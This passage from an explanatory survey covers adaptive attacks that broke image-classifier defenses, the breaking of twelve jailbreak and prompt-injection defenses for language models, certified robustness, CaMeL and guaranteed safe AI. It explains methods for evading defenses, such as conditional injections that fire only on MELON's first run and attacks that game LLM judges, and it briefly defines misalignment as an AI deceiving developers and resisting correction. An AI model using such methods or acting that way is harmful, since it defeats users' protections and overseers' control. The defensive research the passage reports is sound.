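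One of the defenses, *The Odds are Odd*, adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the model's scores change in an unusual way. Its designers reported a 71.4% detection rate. Common attacks leave traces that this test can find. Some make the model far too confident in the wrong answer, and others stop so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise flips the answer back. To evade the test, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary photo from another class and altered the attacked image until the model gave both images nearly the same scores. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. Its designers had wrongly assumed that a test that was good at detecting two popular attacks would detect adversarial examples in general.

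### When the attack pursues the wrong goal

An attack maximizes a loss function, which is a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the maximum can end at an image that the model still classifies correctly. Gradient masking is a different problem, in which the search cannot find the maximum.

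They had expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. The defense trains one detector for each class. Each detector $h_i$ gives the image $x$ a score, the highest score decides the label, and the system rejects the image if even the highest score is too low. For an image whose right label is $y$, the designers' attack maximized the best score among the wrong classes:

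$$L(x)=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x)$$

Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the scores are 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, which gives a loss of 1. The attack then finds a change that raises every score by 10, so the scores become 15, 11 and 10. This raises the loss to 11, which is a large improvement by the attack's measure, but the label is still "cat".

Tramèr and colleagues picked a target label $t$ and maximized its lead over the best of the others:

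$$L_t(x)=h_t(x)-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x)$$

If the target is "dog", this difference is 1 − 5 = −4 before the change and 11 − 15 = −4 after it, so the attack gets no credit for raising all the scores together. The difference is positive exactly when the dog detector wins. Once it is positive, the attack raises the dog score itself so that the system will not reject the image. The attack targets each wrong label in turn and keeps the best result. With the system set to reject 5% of ordinary photos, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, lower than plain adversarial training achieves.

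The defense still has some value, since 37% is far from zero. Tramèr and colleagues also give reasons to think the true figure is not much lower. The defense is simple and has no obvious way to mask gradients, and doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered the figure by only about one more percentage point.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR, another of the thirteen defenses, chooses a label by majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, although they knew this was the wrong target because any two networks can outvote the third. Accuracy still fell to 1.5%, so they did not write a better loss.

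### A defense that ruins gradients on purpose

Most designers who mask gradients do it by accident, but the designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) did it deliberately. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers. A k-WTA layer keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of the numbers.

A k-WTA layer that keeps only the larger of two outputs shows how this affects an attack. Suppose the outputs are 2.00 and 1.99, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The k-WTA layer turns 1.99 into 0, so the result is 2.00. If the attacker raises the second output by 0.02, to 2.01, the layer turns the first output into 0 instead, and the result jumps to −2.01. The attacker can't predict this jump from the gradient, because as long as the second output is smaller, a tiny change to it has no effect on the result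 and its slope is zero. A real network has thousands of outputs that often switch between being kept and being set to 0 as the image changes.

The designers claimed 13.1% accuracy at 8/255 for a normally trained network with k-WTA and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. They had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried images made to fool a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack available to someone who cannot see inside the model. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, saying that such images usually work less than half the time and so can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy of 50% or lower.

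First they ran the ordinary gradient attack for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find failing images only by luck. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from a photo. Within a change of 0.1%, the loss stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again. The gradient was correct at each point but described only a tiny area around it.

What they needed was the general direction of the loss over a wider area. At each step they therefore tried 20,000 random changes with a typical size of 8/255 and estimated an average slope from the results. In effect, they followed a blurred version of the loss:

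$$\bar L(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]$$

Blurring a function with abrupt jumps gives it a gradual slope that an attack can follow. A hundred steps of the attack took about two million model evaluations per photo, which is slow but not difficult. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training without k-WTA gives the same type of network over 40% accuracy under attack. Adding k-WTA removed nearly all of that accuracy. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training was too weak, a problem Tramèr and colleagues found in several of the thirteen defenses they studied.

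### Twelve defenses for language models

Two kinds of attack on language models have prompted a new round of defenses. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, tested twelve of these defenses. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

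The defenses belong to four families. Some add instructions to the prompt or repeat the user's request to keep the model on task. Others train the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden phrase the model must still repeat after reading the suspicious text.

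Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposes attacks, scores the results and revises the best ones. The first uses gradients. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to produce attacks that work. The third is a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier attempts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. The fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks that seemed most likely to succeed.

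| Family | Defense | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 94% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95% |
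| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | over 80% |

The figures for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the MELON figure is for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's.

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark where the model works with tools such as email and a calendar. Nasr and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini with no defense. A fixed attack from AgentDojo never succeeded against it, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Anyone who used that fixed attack to test a defense on GPT-5 Mini would have seen a perfect score with or without the defense.

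The results on GPT-5 Mini also show that some of the defenses help. The search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 75% without it. Nasr and colleagues suspect that a bigger budget would close this gap, and the search's success did vary a lot from run to run. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. PIGuard may therefore be stopping attacks mostly because it blocks harmless and malicious content alike.

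Attacks on MELON provide a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarize what the tools returned. If the model takes the same actions again, they probably came from hidden instructions. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. Given a full description of the defense, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it soon found conditional attacks that take effect only during the first run.

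People did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both had tried, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison slightly favors people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

An attack success rate can measure either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In one competition challenge, only 2.7% of attempts against the model Grok 4 with Spotlighting succeeded, but the defense still failed when counted by scenario.

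Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defenses, those in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so the twelve failures are not evidence against that group. The attacks could not have worked against these defenses in most of the scenarios, because hidden instructions arrive too late to change the plan. But such defenses suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email before it can know what to do.

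### Why language models are harder to test

Everyone can agree on whether an image classifier has mislabeled a cat as guacamole. Rando and colleagues argue that almost nothing about language models is that clear. Jailbreak research studies "harmful" answers, but harm has no formal definition and even people struggle to judge it. A non-expert, for example, can't easily tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

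There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may type. The 8/255 rule makes sense for photos because such a small change leaves a cat looking like a cat. A model should refuse to help build a weapon whatever the prompt looks like, so researchers allow any prompt, and some also let attackers retrain the model. But an attacker can then ask the model to repeat a harmful text the attacker already has, which technically produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Without an agreed limit, it is hard to compare two defenses or to tell whether either works as claimed.

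Automated search is much weaker for text than for images, too. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attack can follow the gradient, but there are no intermediate values between two words. One well-known gradient attack on language models takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a suffix of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The best attacks often come from people and use role-play, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to express as a loss function.

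A failed attack is hard to interpret when its search is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a prompt-injection defense, tried to test it with an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. On most of the models and defenses tested, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper claims robustness only against fixed attacks, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

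Successful attacks can also be misleading, because researchers usually ask another language model to judge the answers. Many judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can fool judges, and a defense that filters answers much as the judge does will get an excellent score while missing whatever the judge misses. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their attacker learned that repeating a phrase many times makes a model likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defense. They ended up checking every successful attack by hand.

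A weak search for attacks makes a defense look better than it is. A judge that is too lenient in counting attacks as successful has the opposite effect, but the two errors can't be relied on to cancel out. Lenient judging is less of a problem in tests of prompt injection, because a program can check whether the model sent the email the attacker asked for.

### The case for optimism

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own pessimism. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a text version of the 8/255 rule, such as limiting attacks to a short prefix, but mostly chose not to. That may well explain the lack of measurable progress, but progress is still just as hard to measure.

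Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a language model never needs to explain how to build a bomb, while an image model has to label guacamole "guacamole" without ever giving a cat that label. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent questions that the model does need to answer.

The strongest practical objection is that companies can stack several imperfect defenses instead of relying on a perfect one. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. An adaptive attacker will look for the attacks that all three miss, so the real figure is worse, and Nasr and colleagues did get past combinations of filters. But most attackers are not that persistent. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated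 attacks. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have clearly protected users, but they worry that these systems are so complicated, and kept so secret, that outsiders cannot test them properly.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are probably harder to attack than older ones on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Results from later in 2026 are somewhat more encouraging.

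In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to attack Google's own models and several others, with up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, with its external safeguards switched off, resisted the first 150 tries in 87 scenarios and all 320 in 66. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 320 in only 10 scenarios, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each did so in one.

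The 87% depends heavily on which model runs the attack. When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios for 150 tries. A tester without access to the strongest attacker would have reported a perfect defense. The strongest attacker worked from a fixed list of strategies. When it instead built its own list and added to it after each success, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 34% to 5%. Kurakin and colleagues did not report this test for Gemini 4 Argon, so 87% may overstate its resistance. On the other hand, the attackers only had to trigger harmless, irrelevant actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor, and a model might be more likely to resist an instruction to steal a password.

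Two other tests from 2026 found that adaptive attacks weakened defenses without defeating them completely. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack each other in 21 scenarios. Only 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude and 7% against GPT-5.4. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defenses for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive one 41.8%. These gaps are much smaller than the jump from 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign.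 Weaker attackers may explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine set-ups, including an output filter that let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The filter has an easier job because it checks only the finished answer, regardless of how the attacker persuaded the model to write it.

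Several newer defenses apply the same idea to actions. They let the model read anything, but a separate program with fixed rules controls what it may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to test two of them, CaMeL and Progent, against an attacker who knows the rules. The attacker would search for text that gets past the program, forge the labels that mark where data came from, and try to trick the people who approve unusual actions. If these attacks almost never succeed, the defenses would be a real advance over the twelve that Nasr and colleagues broke. When the paper came out in June 2026, nobody yet knew whether they would withstand such attacks.

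## What a proof of robustness buys and costs

When a defense survives an attack, the value of the result depends on how good the attack was. A certificate doesn't have this weakness, because it is a proof about every permitted change, including those made by attacks nobody has invented yet.

The toy classifier, which multiplies each of 3,072 numbers by +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, is simple enough to certify by hand. If an attacker can change each number by at most $\epsilon$, the total changes by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × $\epsilon$, or $30.72\,\epsilon$. A photo with a total of 0.9 therefore keeps its label as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.9/30.72, about 7.5/255, so we know it is safe at 7/255 without running an attack.

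A certification method is sound if it never certifies an input that a permitted change could turn into a model failure. It is complete if it also certifies every safe input. Most practical methods are sound but incomplete, so a missing certificate does not show that the model is vulnerable.

Neural networks are much harder to certify than a single sum. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the methods available at the time. Exact methods could determine whether a harmful change exists, but only for networks that compute up to about 100,000 intermediate numbers. Some conservative methods handle larger networks by tracking the range of possible values from layer to layer, but the ranges become too wide. For example, if $u$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, then $u-u$ is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2.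 Over many layers, the extra width can add up until the method can't certify anything.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by certifying a different classifier. They start with any ordinary classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$, which gives the answer that $f$ gives most often when the image is covered in random noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

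Other researchers had already proposed this, but with weaker guarantees. The procedure for certifying an image has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add fresh, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in each copy.
2. Run $f$ on the copies and count the votes. A first batch of 100 copies picks the likely winner, and a second batch of 100,000 measures its support.
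3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $p$ on the true probability that $f$ picks the winner under noise. Cohen and colleagues set the bound so that it has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the winning label and a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If we treat all the other labels as a single rival, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The radius is a Euclidean distance, so we measure a change to an image by squaring the change to each number in the image, adding the squares and taking the square root.

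To see where the formula comes from, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Suppose that $f$ labels a share $p$ of the cloud "cat". When an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. Cohen and colleagues proved that the attacker does best if everything with another label lies straight ahead, behind a flat boundary. In that case, after a move of length $r$, the share labelled "cat" is

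$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If the vote probabilities are all we know about $f$, no method can certify a larger radius.

For example, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, at least 75% of the votes still go to "cat". At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50%, so "cat" is no longer guaranteed a majority.

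A radius of 0.64 is small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each of them by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half of one brightness step in 255. Image files store whole steps, so saving the picture would round the change away. The attacker could instead move about 400 of the numbers by 8 steps each. But moving all of them by 8 steps, as the usual 8/255 limit allows, is a change of length 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius.

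### What the guarantee costs

The noise makes pictures harder to recognize. An ordinary network of the design Cohen and colleagues used labels about 76% of ImageNet photos correctly. Their smoothed versions scored 67% with $\sigma$ at 0.25 and 57% with $\sigma$ at 0.5. The first smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, meaning 49% of photos got both the right label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. The second reached 37% at radius 1. No other certified defense worked on full-size ImageNet photos.

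The figures for small radii have improved since then. A later version of the method uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that one such system correctly classifies 74.4% of clean ImageNet photos. Its certified accuracy is 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, the highest in their comparison at those radii. At radius 2, the best method they tested reached only 25.2%.

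Users still have to choose between accuracy and large certified radii. On CIFAR-10, a model with noise level $\sigma = 0.25$ classifies 86.61% of clean photos correctly but can't certify any of them at radius 1. With $\sigma = 1$, it certifies 19.34% at that radius, but its clean accuracy falls to 47.98%. Sun and colleagues reduce this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each photo. That choice also needs a certificate, because an attacker could change the noise level by changing the photo.

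Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photo. More copies allow larger radii, but the gains shrink quickly. Even if every copy gets the same label, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 2.5$\sigma$, and 100,000 copies about 3.8$\sigma$. Newer methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, achieved by approximating how noise affects the network's output.

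Another way to save time is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. If the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input, a two-class network with output $f(x)$ gives the same answer within a radius of $|f(x)|/K$. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network, and the guarantee doesn't depend on chance. It is hard to find a valid $K$ that is small enough to give a useful radius. The usual bound multiplies the bounds for all the layers, so if each of 50 layers has a bound 10% too high, the result is 117 times too high and the radius 117 times too small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the bound tight with layers that rotate their input without stretching it. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights, while the largest versions of LipNeXt have between one and two billion. LipNeXt improves certified accuracy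 on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over its predecessors.

Accepting a weaker guarantee can also make checking robustness faster. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs less computation and is calibrated on sample images. In its ImageNet experiment, the standard method ran the network 2,000 times per photo and the new test ran it 51 times. The new test approved 56.11% of photos at radius 0.14, compared with 70.06% for the full certificate. It guarantees that, on average, an attacker can change the answer on at most 5% of future images without the test detecting it.

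This guarantee still covers the worst-case change to each image, but it holds only on average across images. It also requires the clean images to come from the same source as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose which photo to submit may be able to pick one from the 5%.

### Why smoothing struggles with per-pixel limits

A Euclidean radius $R$ also gives a guarantee against attackers who may change every number by up to $\epsilon$. If an image has $d$ numbers, the largest such change has length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the guarantee holds for

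$$\epsilon<\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For the same noise and votes, the per-pixel guarantee shrinks as images get larger. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give natural guarantees for other kinds of limit.

Two papers from 2020 mostly ruled this out for per-pixel limits. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that if the noise for each number is drawn independently from the same distribution, the largest certifiable $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Normally distributed noise is therefore already about as good as this approach gets. Noise drawn evenly from a fixed range is worse, because its limit shrinks as $1/d$.

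Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution. They proved that if the guarantee has to hold for every possible base classifier, at least 99% of the components $\eta_i$ of the noise must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_i^2]\;\ge\;C\,d\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Delta$ is the lead in votes above which the guarantee applies. The proof is based on the fact that, if the guarantee holds for every classifier, no classifier can reliably tell the noise from the same noise shifted by a permitted change. In high dimensions, a small change to every number adds up to a long shift, and only very large noise can hide it.

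In the example with 90% of the votes, certifying robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on a 224 by 224 image would take noise with a standard deviation of 9.5. No classifier could classify images with that much noise, because pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show much the same thing. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224 by 224 image into one of 32 by 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 photo, and divides the noise by seven. But noise of 9.5 would still be 1.36 after averaging, which is more than the full range of pixel values and too strong for an image that small.

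On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel limit of 8/255 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.74. The fine-tuned model that Sun and colleagues tested has a certified accuracy of 8.83% at radius 1.75, while the best defended models keep about 73% accuracy at 8/255 against the strongest attacks tried so far. These are different models, and certification methods designed for per-pixel limits can do better than smoothing. Still, anyone who insisted on this kind of proof would have to give up most of the robustness that the best defended models appear to have.

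Blum and colleagues' result covers only methods that assume nothing about the base classifier, so it doesn't apply to a proof that uses the structure of a particular network, as in LipNeXt. But the main attraction of smoothing was that it could certify any classifier.

### Valid certificates that mislead

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the example of a classifier that always returns the same label with 75% of the votes. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, every picture gets a certificate of radius 0.34. If the label is "cat", every picture of a dog is certified as a cat. Researchers avoid this problem by counting only pictures that the classifier labels correctly, but someone using the classifier doesn't know which labels are correct.

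An attacker can exploit this by moving a picture so far that it lands deep inside the region of a wrong label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, ignored the Euclidean limit and looked for large changes that people would not notice. For a wrong label $\bar y$, their attack minimizes

$$L(x+\delta,\bar y)+\lambda_c\,C(\delta)+\lambda_{tv}\,TV(\delta)+\lambda_s\,D(\delta)$$

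The first term is the average loss over many noisy copies, so reducing it makes the classifier give the copies the same wrong label. The other terms penalize changes to the overall colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The result tends to look like a smooth change in lighting. In one example, a certified classifier labels a black swan as a hook.

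The attack found a wrong label for every test image on which the classifier had not abstained. On CIFAR-10, at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$, the attacked images had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. A defender who rejected images with small certified radii would therefore reject more natural images than attacked ones. The advantage did not fully carry over to ImageNet, where attacked images averaged 0.38 and natural ones 0.61 at the same noise level, but to save time the attackers tried only ten wrong labels there.

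Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that small changes to the attacked picture won't change its label. The original picture lies outside the certified radius, so under the threat model the attack does not break the defense. But the Euclidean limit was a stand-in for "changes that should not matter", and a change of lighting shouldn't matter either.

Publishing certificates can also help an attacker by revealing how much an image must be altered before its label could change. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information and makes a median change more than 10% smaller than that of similar attacks. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This seems to conflict with the principle that a defense should not depend on secrecy, although the guarantee still holds if the attacker sees the certificate.

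### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Proofs usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed that rounding alone can make a certificate false. A linear classifier has an exact radius, but a program may compute one that is slightly too large. The researchers moved each input towards the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius and then tried many neighbouring values. The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for some random linear classifiers, and on up to 15% for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. Both rates would have been zero if the certificates were sound. The rates were lower but still above zero under a stricter measure of the size of the changes.

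Many of these violations are tiny, and someone worried about visibly altered photos could ignore an error in the thirteenth decimal place, but the errors can be much larger. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example where smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 although a failing input lies only 0.8 away. The paper's corrected procedure runs at about the same speed as the old one and gives nearly the same certificates for the ordinary image classifiers tested.

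So rounding is mainly a concern when someone may have designed the network to exploit it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a buyer who accepts a network from an untrusted supplier because a verification program approved it. The supplier could adjust the network so that rounding errors make the program miss its failures. The remedy is to model the rounding in the proof, or to round every bound in the safe direction. Jin and colleagues found that subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably work, because the size of the error depends on the network and the data.

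More careful arithmetic can fix a gap between the proof and the program, but not a bad choice of what to prove. Sun and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. This protects against mistakes in the argument, but it can't show whether a theorem about Euclidean distance was the right one to prove.

### Securing an agent without trusting what it reads

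Smoothing works for any base classifier because the proof does not depend on how the network reaches its answers. CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection, applies a similar idea to a whole AI agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden instructions may make a language model write anything, so CaMeL limits what the model's output can do.

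Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a program that opens the meeting notes, finds Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address and the document's name, but can't use tools. Instructions hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the first model never reads the notes.

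They could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against fixed rules. A rule might allow a confidential document to go only to people who already have access to it. If an action would break a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

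The resulting guarantee covers every text that an attacker could plant, so it needs no equivalent of the 8/255 limit. CaMeL also reduces the number of completed tasks less than many weaker defenses do. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The filter PIGuard reduced one model's completed tasks by nearly half and still failed against most adaptive attacks. CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because some plans depend on what the agent finds along the way.

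People have to write the rules, and the guarantee is only as good as those rules. If the rules are too strict, users will face many requests for approval and may start to approve them without reading them. The rules also don't stop an attacker from planting a false statement that ends up in a summary, because an incorrect summary need not involve a forbidden action.

For alignment, CaMeL's most important assumption is that the model writing the program is trying to do what the user asked. CaMeL protects that model from other people's text, but it offers much less protection if the model itself has goals its developers did not intend. An alignment proposal can't assume that the model has no such goals.

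### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover what an AI system does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

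For an insulin pump, the world model could describe how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification could require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below some small $\epsilon$. If nobody is sure which of a set $W$ of world models is correct, the verifier would have to prove the claim for all of them:

$$\text{for every } w\in W:\quad P_w(\text{harm}\mid\text{controller})\le\epsilon$$

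The main objection is that nobody can specify harm in the world this way. A pump has one obvious measurement to protect, but a general-purpose assistant can do harm through advice, persuasion or code that other people run later. A specification also has to refer to things the system can represent. In SmartVault, the building with the guarded diamond, it is easy to specify that the camera must show a diamond, but a thief can satisfy that by tampering with the camera. The owners care whether the diamond is still there, but they don't know how to express that in terms of what the system has learned.

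*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes the related objection that a proof establishes facts about a mathematical model of the world, which the physical world may not match. For some of the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, the biology is too complicated for anyone to model in the necessary detail.

Supporters have several replies. A specification can be deliberately cautious instead of trying to capture everything people value. For instance, it can restrict a system to a narrow list of actions known to be safe, though this also blocks many harmless ones. The world model can include its own uncertainty, and it needs detail only where the specification depends on it. Engineers can also monitor the system after deployment and switch to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model. AI systems may be able to do much of the model writing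 and proof search.

These replies are convincing for pumps, power grids and other systems with a limited job, where engineers already use similar methods. They are less convincing for a general-purpose assistant. A cautious specification might permit so little that nobody would use the system, and a monitor can catch only the errors that show up in its observations before the damage is done. AI that is better at proving theorems would help with the verifier, but people would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

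### What an alignment certificate would have to cover

The certificate for an image concerns one trained model, one image and one precisely defined set of changes:

$$\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2<R:\quad g(x+\delta)=g(x)$$

A certificate for an alignment proposal would have to cover far more. A proposal describes a method of training, and the same method can produce different systems depending on the data and on chance. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of systems it could produce, $W$ the set of ways the world might be, and $S(M,w)$ the situations that system $M$ could meet in world $w$. The claim would be

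$$\text{for every } M\in\mathcal{M},\; w\in W,\; s\in S(M,w):\quad M \text{ causes no serious harm in } s$$

Developers could simplify this by training a system first and certifying only the result, as researchers do with image classifiers. That would replace $\mathcal{M}$ with a single known system but leave the other two sets. The situations are especially hard to list because they depend on $M$. Unlike a photo classifier's outputs, an AI agent's actions help determine what it will face later. There is also no natural starting point like the original photo, and no distance for judging which situations are close enough to one that people have checked.

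A certificate could allow a small probability of failure, as smoothing does. But in smoothing, the defenders add the random noise themselves, so they know its exact distribution and can calculate the 0.1% chance of failure. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for the systems that training might produce or the situations those systems might encounter. An alignment certificate that stated a probability of failure would need some other justification for it.

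## The builder-breaker method in alignment research

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, does not expect anyone to prove that a powerful AI system is safe. In *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that the best he hopes for is some convincing arguments, backed by years of people looking for a failure story without finding one. A failure story is a plausible, step-by-step account of how a proposal could lead to serious misalignment.

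Christiano uses "serious misalignment" to mean that an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects proposals that aren't competitive, which means they cost much more than training an equally capable system without them. He rules out a proposal if there is even one plausible story in which either problem occurs.

The standard is strict, but Christiano thinks it could make the research easier in some ways. It often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also test proposals on very simple imaginary cases, since a proposal that should always work has to work in those too. He guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a proposal for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

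### The moves

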